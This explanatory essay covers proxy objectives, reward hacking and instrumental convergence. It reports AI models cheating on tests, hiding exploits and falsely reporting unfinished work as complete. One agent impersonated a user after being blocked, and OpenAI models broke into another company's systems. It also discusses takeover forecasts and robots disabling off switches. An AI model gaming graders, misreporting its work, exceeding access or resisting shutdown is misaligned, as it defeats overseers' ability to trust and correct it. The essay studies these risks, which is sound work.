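The paper's estimate is much higher. It suggests that specifying one outcome for the coding agent, a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the list would need millions or billions of such records. But each entry needs only enough information to pick out *some* safe outcome, which can be much less than it takes to describe one in full. If one record in a thousand is safe, ten bits are enough to pick one out, however long the records are.

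At an attainability of one in a million, the bound reaches one terabyte only if the baseline term has nearly five million zeros after the decimal point, so safe outcomes would have to be astronomically rare. They might be if an outcome is an exact arrangement of atoms, since hardly any random arrangement contains a living person. At that level of detail, attainability would also be far below one in a billion.

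Such fine descriptions, though, make another assumption hard to believe. The theorem treats the value of each outcome as independent of the value of every other, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar outcomes. But if two records of the grid differed only in one timestamp, anyone who learned that one of them was fine would conclude that the other was too.

The paper answers this objection with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into clusters. Value is the same throughout a cluster and independent between clusters. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching a cluster. The paper argues that clustering barely helps, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. If all the outcomes in a cluster are attainable together or not at all, the cluster is no easier to reach than any one of its members.

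That is a strong condition. A competent operator can almost never bring about one exact record of next year's grid, but can nearly always bring about some record in which the lights stay on. Suppose a cluster has a million members, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then about 63 per cent, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four.

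The assumptions are therefore hard to satisfy together, because it is most plausible that safe outcomes are rare when the descriptions are very fine, but independence is most plausible when they are coarse. The theorem also assumes that what people value is unrelated to what is attainable, whereas most people want things that have been attainable before, such as food, company and working electricity. The theorem identifies conditions under which writing a safe objective would be hopeless, but gives little reason to think that they hold.

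### One wrong state

Cross and colleagues ask how many mistakes a proxy can contain before a catastrophe becomes possible. In their simplest model, the world has finitely many states, and people give each one a value from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best imaginable. Training guarantees only that the machine's values differ from people's in at most a certain share of the states.

In one formal model, an optimiser is defined by how it changes the probabilities of states. Every state starts with a nonzero probability, and with no optimisation pressure these probabilities stay the same. Increasing the pressure never lowers the expected score on the optimiser's objective. As the pressure grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states whose score is close to the maximum. A proxy objective is catastrophic if, for every such optimiser and every such starting distribution, increasing the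 pressure eventually brings expected true value down to that of the worst state.

Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy exists whenever training allows an error in even one state, provided that people consider no available state perfect and do not value all the states equally. The proof constructs such a proxy by giving the worst state a score of 1 and leaving every other value unchanged. Their example is a railway junction where a machine controls two switches.

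| Setting | Human value | Machine's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

One common kind of optimiser multiplies the probability of each state by e^(k × score), where k is the optimisation pressure, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If all four settings start equally likely, the probability of the crash rises from 0.25 to 0.31 at k = 1, to 0.70 at k = 10 and to more than 0.99 at k = 50. Twenty switches would have more than a million settings, so even an error rate of one in a million would allow one fatal mistake.

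The requirement is less strict if people regard some states as perfect, because a catastrophic proxy must then be wrong about all of those states and at least one other. But in a continuous world, where small changes in the state make small changes in value, only complete accuracy is enough. A proxy can match human values almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike in value at the worst state.

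These theorems show that a bad proxy exists, which is much weaker than showing that training would find it. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that the proxy with the spike is not particularly natural and that they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned when the accuracy requirement is strong. To estimate the danger, we would need to know which objectives training tends to produce. There is some evidence that training favours simple objectives, but they explain that this gives no definite probability without further assumptions.

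A crude calculation shows how much the outcome depends on the kind of error. If one of the four human values at the junction, chosen at random, is replaced with a random number between 0 and 1, the crash gets the highest score only one time in forty. If there are a million states, none worth more than 0.9 to people, and one value in a thousand is replaced in the same way, about a hundred states will get a mistaken score above 0.9. A strong optimiser will then almost certainly choose a state with a mistaken score, but it will usually be an ordinary state and only rarely the worst one.

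### When the highest scores are mistakes

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this kind of selection in language model training. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements to predict which answers people would prefer. The reward is the true value of an answer plus an error. To stop the language model from exploiting the errors, developers usually penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. They measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs and is zero when the models behave identically.

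Whether this penalty works depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so the original model makes an error above 1,000 once in a billion answers. Raising that to one answer in a hundred adds at least 10 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Making errors above 100,000 in one answer in ten thousand also adds at least 10, at a divergence of about 0.0024. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, each change would require a KL divergence of about 10.

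If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an enormous reward while staying arbitrarily close to its original behaviour and becoming no more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this result "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The word "catastrophic" is misleading, because in their theorem optimisation fails to make the model more useful but doesn't make it less useful.

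They also prove that more optimisation of a flawed proxy is sometimes better. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes true value grow without limit.

To see which case applied in practice, they tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 30,000 sequences of random text fragments and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on the random sequences. A search for high-scoring inputs also found nothing extreme. If a model had given the best input found as one answer in a hundred, its average reward would have risen by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of more than 13. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and later reward models may behave differently.

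Light-tailed errors are not enough if they depend on an answer's true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably do. Suppose a reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but noisy about mediocre ones. The model can be correct on average at every level of quality, yet its highest scores will go almost entirely to mediocre answers.

Human judgement can introduce errors that depend on what people want. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) consider a proxy that gives some reward to a useful step as well as to the goal it leads to. Their example has three states. A machine in the common state earns no points, and each attempt to leave has a small probability of success. If it succeeds, it enters an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point each turn. From there it can move to the goal, which is worth many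 points, and then it returns to the common state.

Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is one in a hundred. A machine that always moves on earns about 0.97 per turn on average, while one that stays in the intermediate state earns −1 per turn, the worst possible result. Suppose the proxy gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1 and is otherwise correct. Staying there then scores 1 per turn, and moving on scores about 0.99. A machine that optimises the proxy therefore stays there forever because of an error of 2 on a scale of about 100.

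Reward learning can easily produce this error. People who compare two clips of a machine at work tend to prefer the one in which it gets closer to the goal. A common training method treats this preference as evidence that being closer is good in itself. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent trained this way to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which stayed indefinitely at the top of a ladder on the route to a key. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient would stop coming, so the therapist never moves on to longer exercises.

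Their theorem covers only the three-state world, but they expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and a machine can linger in a useful but unrewarding one. They also point out that if people want a machine to shut down and its proxy rewards steps towards shutdown, the machine may stay on to keep taking those steps. It would then survive because its objective is confused, rather than because survival is generally useful, as instrumental convergence describes.

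### Weaker optimisation

A common remedy for these results is to optimise the flawed objective less strongly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* includes a theorem, Goldilocks' Law, about a system that starts with an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. The system favours those that score well on the proxy, but is penalised for moving away from the even mixture, as measured by KL divergence. If some of these policies may be better than others, then for any limit on information, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a level of optimisation pressure at which the system does better than its starting point.

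Like the railway theorem, this is only an existence result. The improvement may be tiny, and the theorem does not help designers find the right proxy or pressure. The paper also acknowledges that limiting a system's capabilities limits its value.

Neth suggests finding the right optimisation pressure by trial, a method he calls "chill optimization". People choose the best proxy they can and let the machine optimise it until true value starts to fall. Then they stop the machine and look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether true value is rising or falling. The method does not guarantee reaching the best state, and true value may start falling at once.

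It also depends on people noticing the fall in time and on the machine letting them switch it off. In the earlier example that began at (3, 3), people who notice only after the machine has taken one unit of beauty have gained nothing, and those who notice after two are worse off than when they started. Neth adds that people may misjudge the cause, because a war or a natural disaster can lower true value while the machine is doing good.

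Developers can instead limit optimisation from the start by keeping a system close to a base policy, such as the behaviour of a language model before reward training. The KL penalty does this, but it limits only the average departure from the base policy. In the heavy-tailed example, a KL divergence of just 0.0024 still allowed an event to become a hundred billion times more likely.

A quantiliser sets a stricter limit. Jessica Taylor proposed it in work that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, announced in *New paper* (2015). The announcement gives the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market and which does not care whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would take the most profitable action available. A q-quantiliser, as defined in *when to use quantilization*, instead ranks the actions in a base distribution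 by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

Suppose the base distribution is what human traders do, and q is one per cent. The quantiliser is then at most a hundred times as likely as the traders to take any given action. If the traders would cause a crash one time in a million, the quantiliser would cause one at most one time in ten thousand, however inaccurately the objective scores crashes. In general, if harm is never negative, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

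The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution is already very safe. *When to use quantilization* suggests that it might be, because teachers may forget to mention some possible failures but should not overlook the mistakes they often make themselves. The limit on how much more likely an action can become applies to good actions too. If people would come up with a cure for a disease once in a trillion attempts, a one per cent quantiliser finds it at most once in ten billion. Reducing q allows more original plans but weakens the protection by the same factor.

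Long tasks further weaken the restraint that quantilising provides. If an agent quantilises each of ten successive decisions with q at ten per cent, a particular sequence of ten actions can become ten billion times as likely as it was under the base policy. Choosing among complete plans avoids this multiplication, but the agent then has to rank those plans in advance. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs*, a mathematical treatment of repeated decisions, builds the restraint into the reward as a penalty and shows that computing such a policy is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation. The computation may therefore be manageable, but designers still need a base policy that is safe over the whole task and good enough to be worth improving.

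## What happens when real systems are trained hard on a proxy?

The theorems about proxies describe idealised optimisers, but researchers can also train a real system only on a flawed reward and measure how well it does by the true one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, did this with nine flawed rewards in four simulated tasks. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training makes the ones that earn reward more likely. To test the effect of making the optimiser more capable, they varied the size of the neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

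| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic rules | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic rules | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
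| Riverraid, a video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

When average speed was the proxy, small networks learned to let a self-driving car join a motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size kept the car waiting on the slip road instead. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to make room, but the average commute became much longer because the passengers in the waiting car were stuck.

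These abrupt changes were hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. Checking beforehand that the proxy was correlated with the true reward would not have helped much, because the two were correlated in most of the tasks, including some where true reward later fell. Pan and colleagues also tested three automatic detectors that compared a network's behaviour with that of a trusted one. Each did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

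Four of the nine proxies included the right considerations but gave them the wrong weights. Only one of these lowered true reward as the networks grew, though the Riverraid proxy that undervalued smooth movement also lowered it with longer training rather than larger networks. The other five measured something else or covered only part of the road, and four of them lowered true reward as the networks grew. This fits the theorems, in which leaving out a feature is usually worse than undervaluing it, but nine hand-made examples can't establish a rule.

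Whether a result counts as a failure also depends on what the researchers chose as the true objective. In the insulin task, larger networks did more to protect the patient from dangerously low blood sugar, which many patients would want even at a higher cost. Pan and colleagues count the result as a failure because they imagine a poorer patient who wants the cheapest treatment, and the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented.

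### The rise and fall of true reward

The reward models that developers use to train language models are proxies too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true reward changes as a language model is optimised to score higher on such a proxy. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

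They optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Either way, the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R is the gain in gold score since the start, the curves that fitted best were

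best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much true reward optimisation gains at first, and β how quickly losses offset those gains. In the first formula, true reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In the second, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

If α were 1 and β were 0.2, which are made-up values, true reward would peak when the proxy chose among about 1,400 answers. Choosing among 60,000 would lose only about 7 per cent of the gain at that peak, and losing all of it would take some 200 billion. Best-of-n sampling is a rather weak optimiser, and a developer who used it would usually run out of money before doing much harm. Gao and colleagues proposed the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for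 up to 60,000.

Larger reward models gave better results, and the coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every size while β fell as size increased. More training data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not make the problem worse. One with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points. Pan and colleagues found otherwise, perhaps because their larger networks discovered new strategies. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that are.

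In these runs, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the true reward at any given KL distance, though the researchers suspect that this depends on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for instance, the proxy may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They prove that the fall would not occur if the proxy were simply the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, because a higher proxy score would then always mean a higher gold score on average.

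The gold model only stands in for a person, and the experiment leaves out the further gap between what people choose and what they actually want. Still, the general pattern has held with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined training that uses human preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The formula from reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of true reward. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the effect.

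### Cheating on tests

Much of the recent evidence comes from coding, where a program can grade a model's work by running tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for writing code that works. A model can raise its score by improving the code, but also by finding the expected answers or changing the tests.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It adds that prompts can affect such rates, and that its estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating.

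How often models cheat depends heavily on the task. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, in which models cheated in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4 per cent) by finding published solutions or overwriting tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses coding tasks altered so that no honest solution can pass, which means every pass is a cheat. Frontier models passed often, and stronger models generally cheated more. Ryan Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cheated on similar impossible tasks about 20 per cent of the time even when clearly told not to.

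These figures do not form a trend, because the 3.4 per cent is a share of successes on tasks that a model could also solve honestly, while the 20 per cent comes from tasks where the only alternative to cheating is to fail. A user should expect a rate closer to the first figure on ordinary work and closer to the second on work beyond the model's ability. Instructions help, but the result for Mythos Preview shows that a plain prohibition is not enough to prevent cheating.

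### Working for the grader

A model can cheat without knowing it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A well-known game-playing agent that steered a boat in circles to collect points was reward hacking, although it had no concept of reward. A model that refrains from tampering with tests only because a grader might notice is reward-seeking without hacking. Its behaviour is fine, but it loses its reason to behave that way when nobody is checking.

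Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell a reward-seeking model from one that does what its developers intend. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

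A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version's honesty therefore depended mostly on what it had learned the grader rewards, and this dependence had grown during training. A milder test, about coding style choices such as single or double quotation marks, showed a similar average rise across 14 sets of coding tasks, though the rise varied between sets.

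This is some of the best evidence for Yudkowsky's version of step 1, in which training itself produces the wrong goal, but it comes from a single training run. OpenAI never released these versions. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. They also found that training a different model to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

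In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study of models that had learned to hack rewards in the company's production training. Højmark and colleagues cite it, with related work, as evidence that training on open reward hacking makes models misbehave more in situations unlike the training. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study for the risk that a model will sabotage research.

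The Anthropic researchers reduced the spread with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that the hack is acceptable. A model that uses the hack is then no longer disobeying instructions. If the hack does less damage to a model's character when the instructions permit it, then part of the damage must come from learning to defy instructions rather than from the hack itself. Højmark and colleagues call the remedy partial, because models trained this way can still generalise badly.

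Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that the more obvious remedy, catching and penalising the cheating, can fail because cheating may still earn more on average than honesty. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds one time in five, a forbidden shortcut always works, and success earns 1 point. A monitor catches the shortcut one time in ten and deducts 5 points. The shortcut then earns 0.5 points on average and an honest attempt 0.2, so training favours the shortcut. If the developers double the detection rate, the shortcut's average falls to zero and honest attempts earn more. But if the model learns to hide half of its violations from the better monitor, the shortcut's average returns to 0.5.

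Baum makes an argument about incentives but doesn't measure the problem. Hu and colleagues describe the same problem in practice, in models that learned to trick an AI judge or to cheat too subtly for it to notice. As an alternative, they let the model learn from the hacks that a monitor detects, but confine this learning to a separate set of parameters, which they delete afterwards. In their experiments, which used only small models with simple monitors, this also prevented hacks that the monitor could not detect.

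### Work that looks finished

Tests give a clear record of cheating, but most work has no such tests. Without them, optimising a proxy is likely to produce work that looks better than it is. Greenblatt's April 2026 essay describes this in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks, the models often stopped early, reported that they had finished and played down whatever was missing.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running several operations at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its report, the model described the old code as deliberately kept for compatibility with earlier versions. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it replied that it had not.

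The models usually gave honest answers of this kind when he asked. He had not seen Anthropic's models tell a clear and obviously deliberate lie, apart from some false claims to have completed a checklist. On certain very hard tasks, though, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time. Other AI systems he assigned to review the work often accepted the flattering reports.

Greenblatt's account rests largely on his own use, which he says is unusual because he gives models very hard tasks and leaves them to work alone for long periods. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of the behaviour he describes. Some of it may also be incompetence. He attributes the behaviour to training that rewarded work for looking good to graders who could not check it properly. He suspects the models have a jumble of habits that did well in training, rather than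 a coherent hidden goal.

He gave about a 70 per cent chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks as hard for future models as his were for these models. He thought the behaviour was very likely to persist on work where even experts disagree about quality, because developers have no good way to grade such work.

### Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback and now heads the Alignment Research Center, drew a much darker conclusion in a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened by claiming there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He puts the risk at roughly 50% if development continues as fast as possible. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with people no more able to stop them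 than a private citizen would be to stop the US military.

The lectures connect this forecast to the evidence about proxies. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and his host, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, warned that training on human ratings rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a UK AI Security Institute test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to complete a challenge. When the project's human maintainer blocked it, the agent posed as another user to make the code seem reasonable. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano also said models can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

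The forecast of one in two can't be derived from the rates in this section alone. It also depends on how quickly AI improves, and on whether a system that games its grading would go on to take control from people. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from soon afterwards, records an estimate of about one in three for superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Patel's summary adds that fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models. Christiano's fear is therefore that the present fixes will stop working at about the time when failure becomes very harmful, rather than that today's cheating will simply grow into a takeover.

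### Were the failures harmless?

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still see reward hacking as an ordinary engineering fault. The car on the slip road existed only in a simulator, the overoptimised language models of 2022 wrote poor answers that nobody had to read, and Greenblatt lost only some time. In nearly every known case, somebody noticed the problem and developers corrected the reward or the test. The sceptic takes this long record of finding and fixing faults as a reason for confidence.

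The usual reply is that these systems did little harm because they could do so little. A network that controls a simulated car cannot hurt anyone, whatever its reward. These cases therefore show that weak systems with flawed objectives do limited harm, which both sides already believed.

An incident in 2026 supports this reply. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A highly capable research model that OpenAI had not released was chiefly responsible, and the company calls this the most severe activity of its kind that it has found. The model's motive resembles that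 of a model that looks up test answers, but this one was able to break into another company to get what it needed.

The incident also weakens the argument from patching. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs, some weeks earlier, that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. People can fix a fault only once they recognise it, and better cheating is harder to recognise. Still, OpenAI found out what had happened and published an account, so in this case people kept the ability to investigate and correct the system.

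The sceptic has a stronger case about the size of the harm. A break-in is far worse than a wasted afternoon but far from a catastrophe, and no experiment has measured how harm grows with capability beyond existing systems. The models in these cases also cheated for the sake of a particular task. A model whose only goal is a good score on one test has little use for the stolen answers once the test is over, and it would need some further reason to keep its access or stop people from revoking it.

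## Why would agents with different goals want the same means?

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, an AI system whose goals extend beyond a test has a reason to keep stolen access after the test ends. Access, like money or time, will probably help with whatever the system tries next.

Stephen Omohundro pioneered the argument in a 2008 conference paper, "The Basic AI Drives". His example was a robot with the seemingly harmless goal of playing chess. If the robot can foresee the effects of its actions, it has a reason to stop people from turning it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, which would help it play better, and to protect its goal, because it would lose interest in chess if someone rewrote that goal. Omohundro concluded that all advanced AI systems were likely to show a number of "drives", which he defined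 as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Part of the argument came from economics. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what it had at the start, but with less money. Omohundro expected that a self-improving machine would remove such inconsistencies, and so become more like an expected-utility maximiser.

*Instrumental succession*, a paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, explains that Omohundro used "drive" to mean a disposition and nothing conscious, but that some readers still thought the word implied desire. Bostrom was one of them, and in 2012 he restated the idea without it. His instrumental convergence thesis is that several instrumental values are useful to agents with a wide range of final goals, in many different situations, because attaining them makes success more likely. He writes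 that this implies the values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

### Bostrom's five means

The first of these means is self-preservation. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. Nobody has given it the goal of staying alive, but, as Russell puts it, it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, and that it otherwise always succeeds. Disabling its off switch first would raise its chance of success from 95 to 100 per cent. If the robot values only the coffee and disabling the switch has no other effect on its chance of success, it will disable the switch. But if doing so would alarm people in the office enough that they removed its battery one time in ten, its chance of success would be only 90 per cent, and it would do better to leave the switch alone.

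Bostrom allows that software may not need to preserve any particular body, since it can move to another machine or copy itself. A robot sent to fetch coffee may not need to survive if an identical robot in the next room can fetch it just as reliably. Some goals even require the agent's destruction, such as a torpedo's goal of blowing up its target.

The second is keeping one's goals because, as Bostrom had already pointed out in 2003, a paperclip maximiser that turned into a stamp maximiser would make no more paperclips. He thinks that for software agents this is in a way more basic than survival, since a copy with the same goal can carry on the work after the original is gone.

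He also lists several exceptions here. An agent might change its goals to become a more trustworthy partner, as a merchant might if he could make himself incapable of wanting to cheat. It might change them because it has a final goal about what sort of agent to be, or drop a part of its goal that takes up memory and will almost never affect a decision. If its picture of the world changes, it may have to translate the old goal into new terms. He describes an agent that adopts a kinder goal because its choice is evidence that similar agents elsewhere in the universe will do the same.

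Better thinking helps because it leads to better decisions. Bostrom refers to the standard formal measure of the value of information. It is the expected result of the best decision made with the information, minus that of the best decision made without it. Suppose a paperclip maker can buy wire that will certainly yield 100 paperclips, or risky wire that is equally likely to yield 300 or none. Without more information it should buy the risky wire, for an average of 150. If it could test the risky wire first, it would get 300 half the time and fall back on the safe wire otherwise, for an average of 200, so the test is worth 50 paperclips. By this measure, information never has negative value, though it has no value if it will never affect a decision.

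The measure assumes that other agents cannot see what the agent knows. If they can, ignorance may be an advantage, as it is for a bank clerk who plainly does not know the combination of the safe. Thinking also uses resources, and some agents do better without it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

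Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials. A paperclip maximiser with finer manufacturing tools, for example, wastes less steel. Bostrom describes exceptions to the pursuit of better technology for a "singleton", his term for a single world authority with no rivals. It would not face the arms races that push present-day governments to develop weapons, and it might avoid some technologies because they would take too many resources or make rebellion easier. It might also have a final value that forbids them, or have promised not to develop them.

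Resources are useful for nearly everything physical, and Bostrom argues that their usefulness need not run out at the edge of the solar system. A possible objection is that an impatient agent, which values future gains less the longer it has to wait, would eventually stop expanding. Bostrom replies that future costs shrink in the same way. If each year's delay multiplies value by d, a number below 1, then a space probe launched in year t is worth

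dᵗ × (r − c)

where c is its cost at launch and r is the value, also at launch, of what it will bring in. The factor dᵗ makes the total smaller but never changes its sign, so if r and c stay the same, a probe worth launching today is worth launching in a hundred million years. The agent stops if something else becomes a better use of its effort.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any price

Bostrom's definition begins with what would help an agent and ends with what the agent is likely to do. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two and adds a third claim, which the argument for human disempowerment needs:

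- Goal realisation: certain means would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

Thorstad quotes three recent statements of the thesis by other philosophers, and all of them include only the goal realisation claim. That claim is the easiest to accept, and someone who accepts it can easily assume that the other claims follow from it.

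He shows why they don't with an example about himself. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise on these values but would not abandon them, even for a great gain.

A defender could answer that the robbery does not really help Thorstad once everything he values counts as part of his goal, because the harm to others lowers his expected utility by more than the money raises it. This is correct, but the defender has then conceded that whether a means is worth taking depends on what else the agent cares about, and the thesis is meant to hold for agents we know hardly anything about. The step from goal realisation to goal pursuit is safest for an agent with a single goal, like the coffee robot, and becomes less safe with each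 other concern the agent has.

The example still leaves room for some goal pursuit. Thorstad says that he very much hopes to receive his monthly salary, so he does pursue money, by means that his other values permit. Most people do the same, far fewer rob banks, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks people don't try to rule the world partly because they expect to fail, but also because most of them find the prospect unattractive. Humans may be a poor guide to machines, which need not share human scruples if the orthogonality thesis is true. But the thesis doesn't establish that machines will lack those scruples, so someone who predicts a catastrophe has to argue separately that the scruples will be missing or too weak.

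### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute one of the five means, even in the modest form of goal pursuit. They argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's thesis concerns only means-rationality. On one common account, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, an agent that wants an end but refuses the necessary means can become coherent again by dropping the end. For example, a would-be concert pianist who hates practising can either practise or give up the ambition.

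In a discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on the forum LessWrong, a critic gives a simplified version of one of the paper's cases. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing it, and on the second day she stops because she no longer wants a blue wall. Southan and his co-authors hold that she never failed to take a means her goal required while she had that goal.

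The critic replies that there was such a moment, when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted a blue wall then, and she could see that she wouldn't get one without the button. The paper anticipates this reply and answers that an agent who abandons a goal fails to achieve it only later, when the goal is no longer hers. But as the critic says, means-irrationality is not taking the necessary means to one's goal, whether or not failure follows. Someone who sets out across a desert without water is irrational when they leave home, even if it happens to rain.

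Other commenters put the dispute into symbols. Let Vₜ(s) be the value of a state s by the goal that the agent has at time t, and let sₜ be the state of the world at that time. An agent might choose its actions to maximise either of two sums:

Σ V₀(sₜ) or Σ Vₜ(sₜ)

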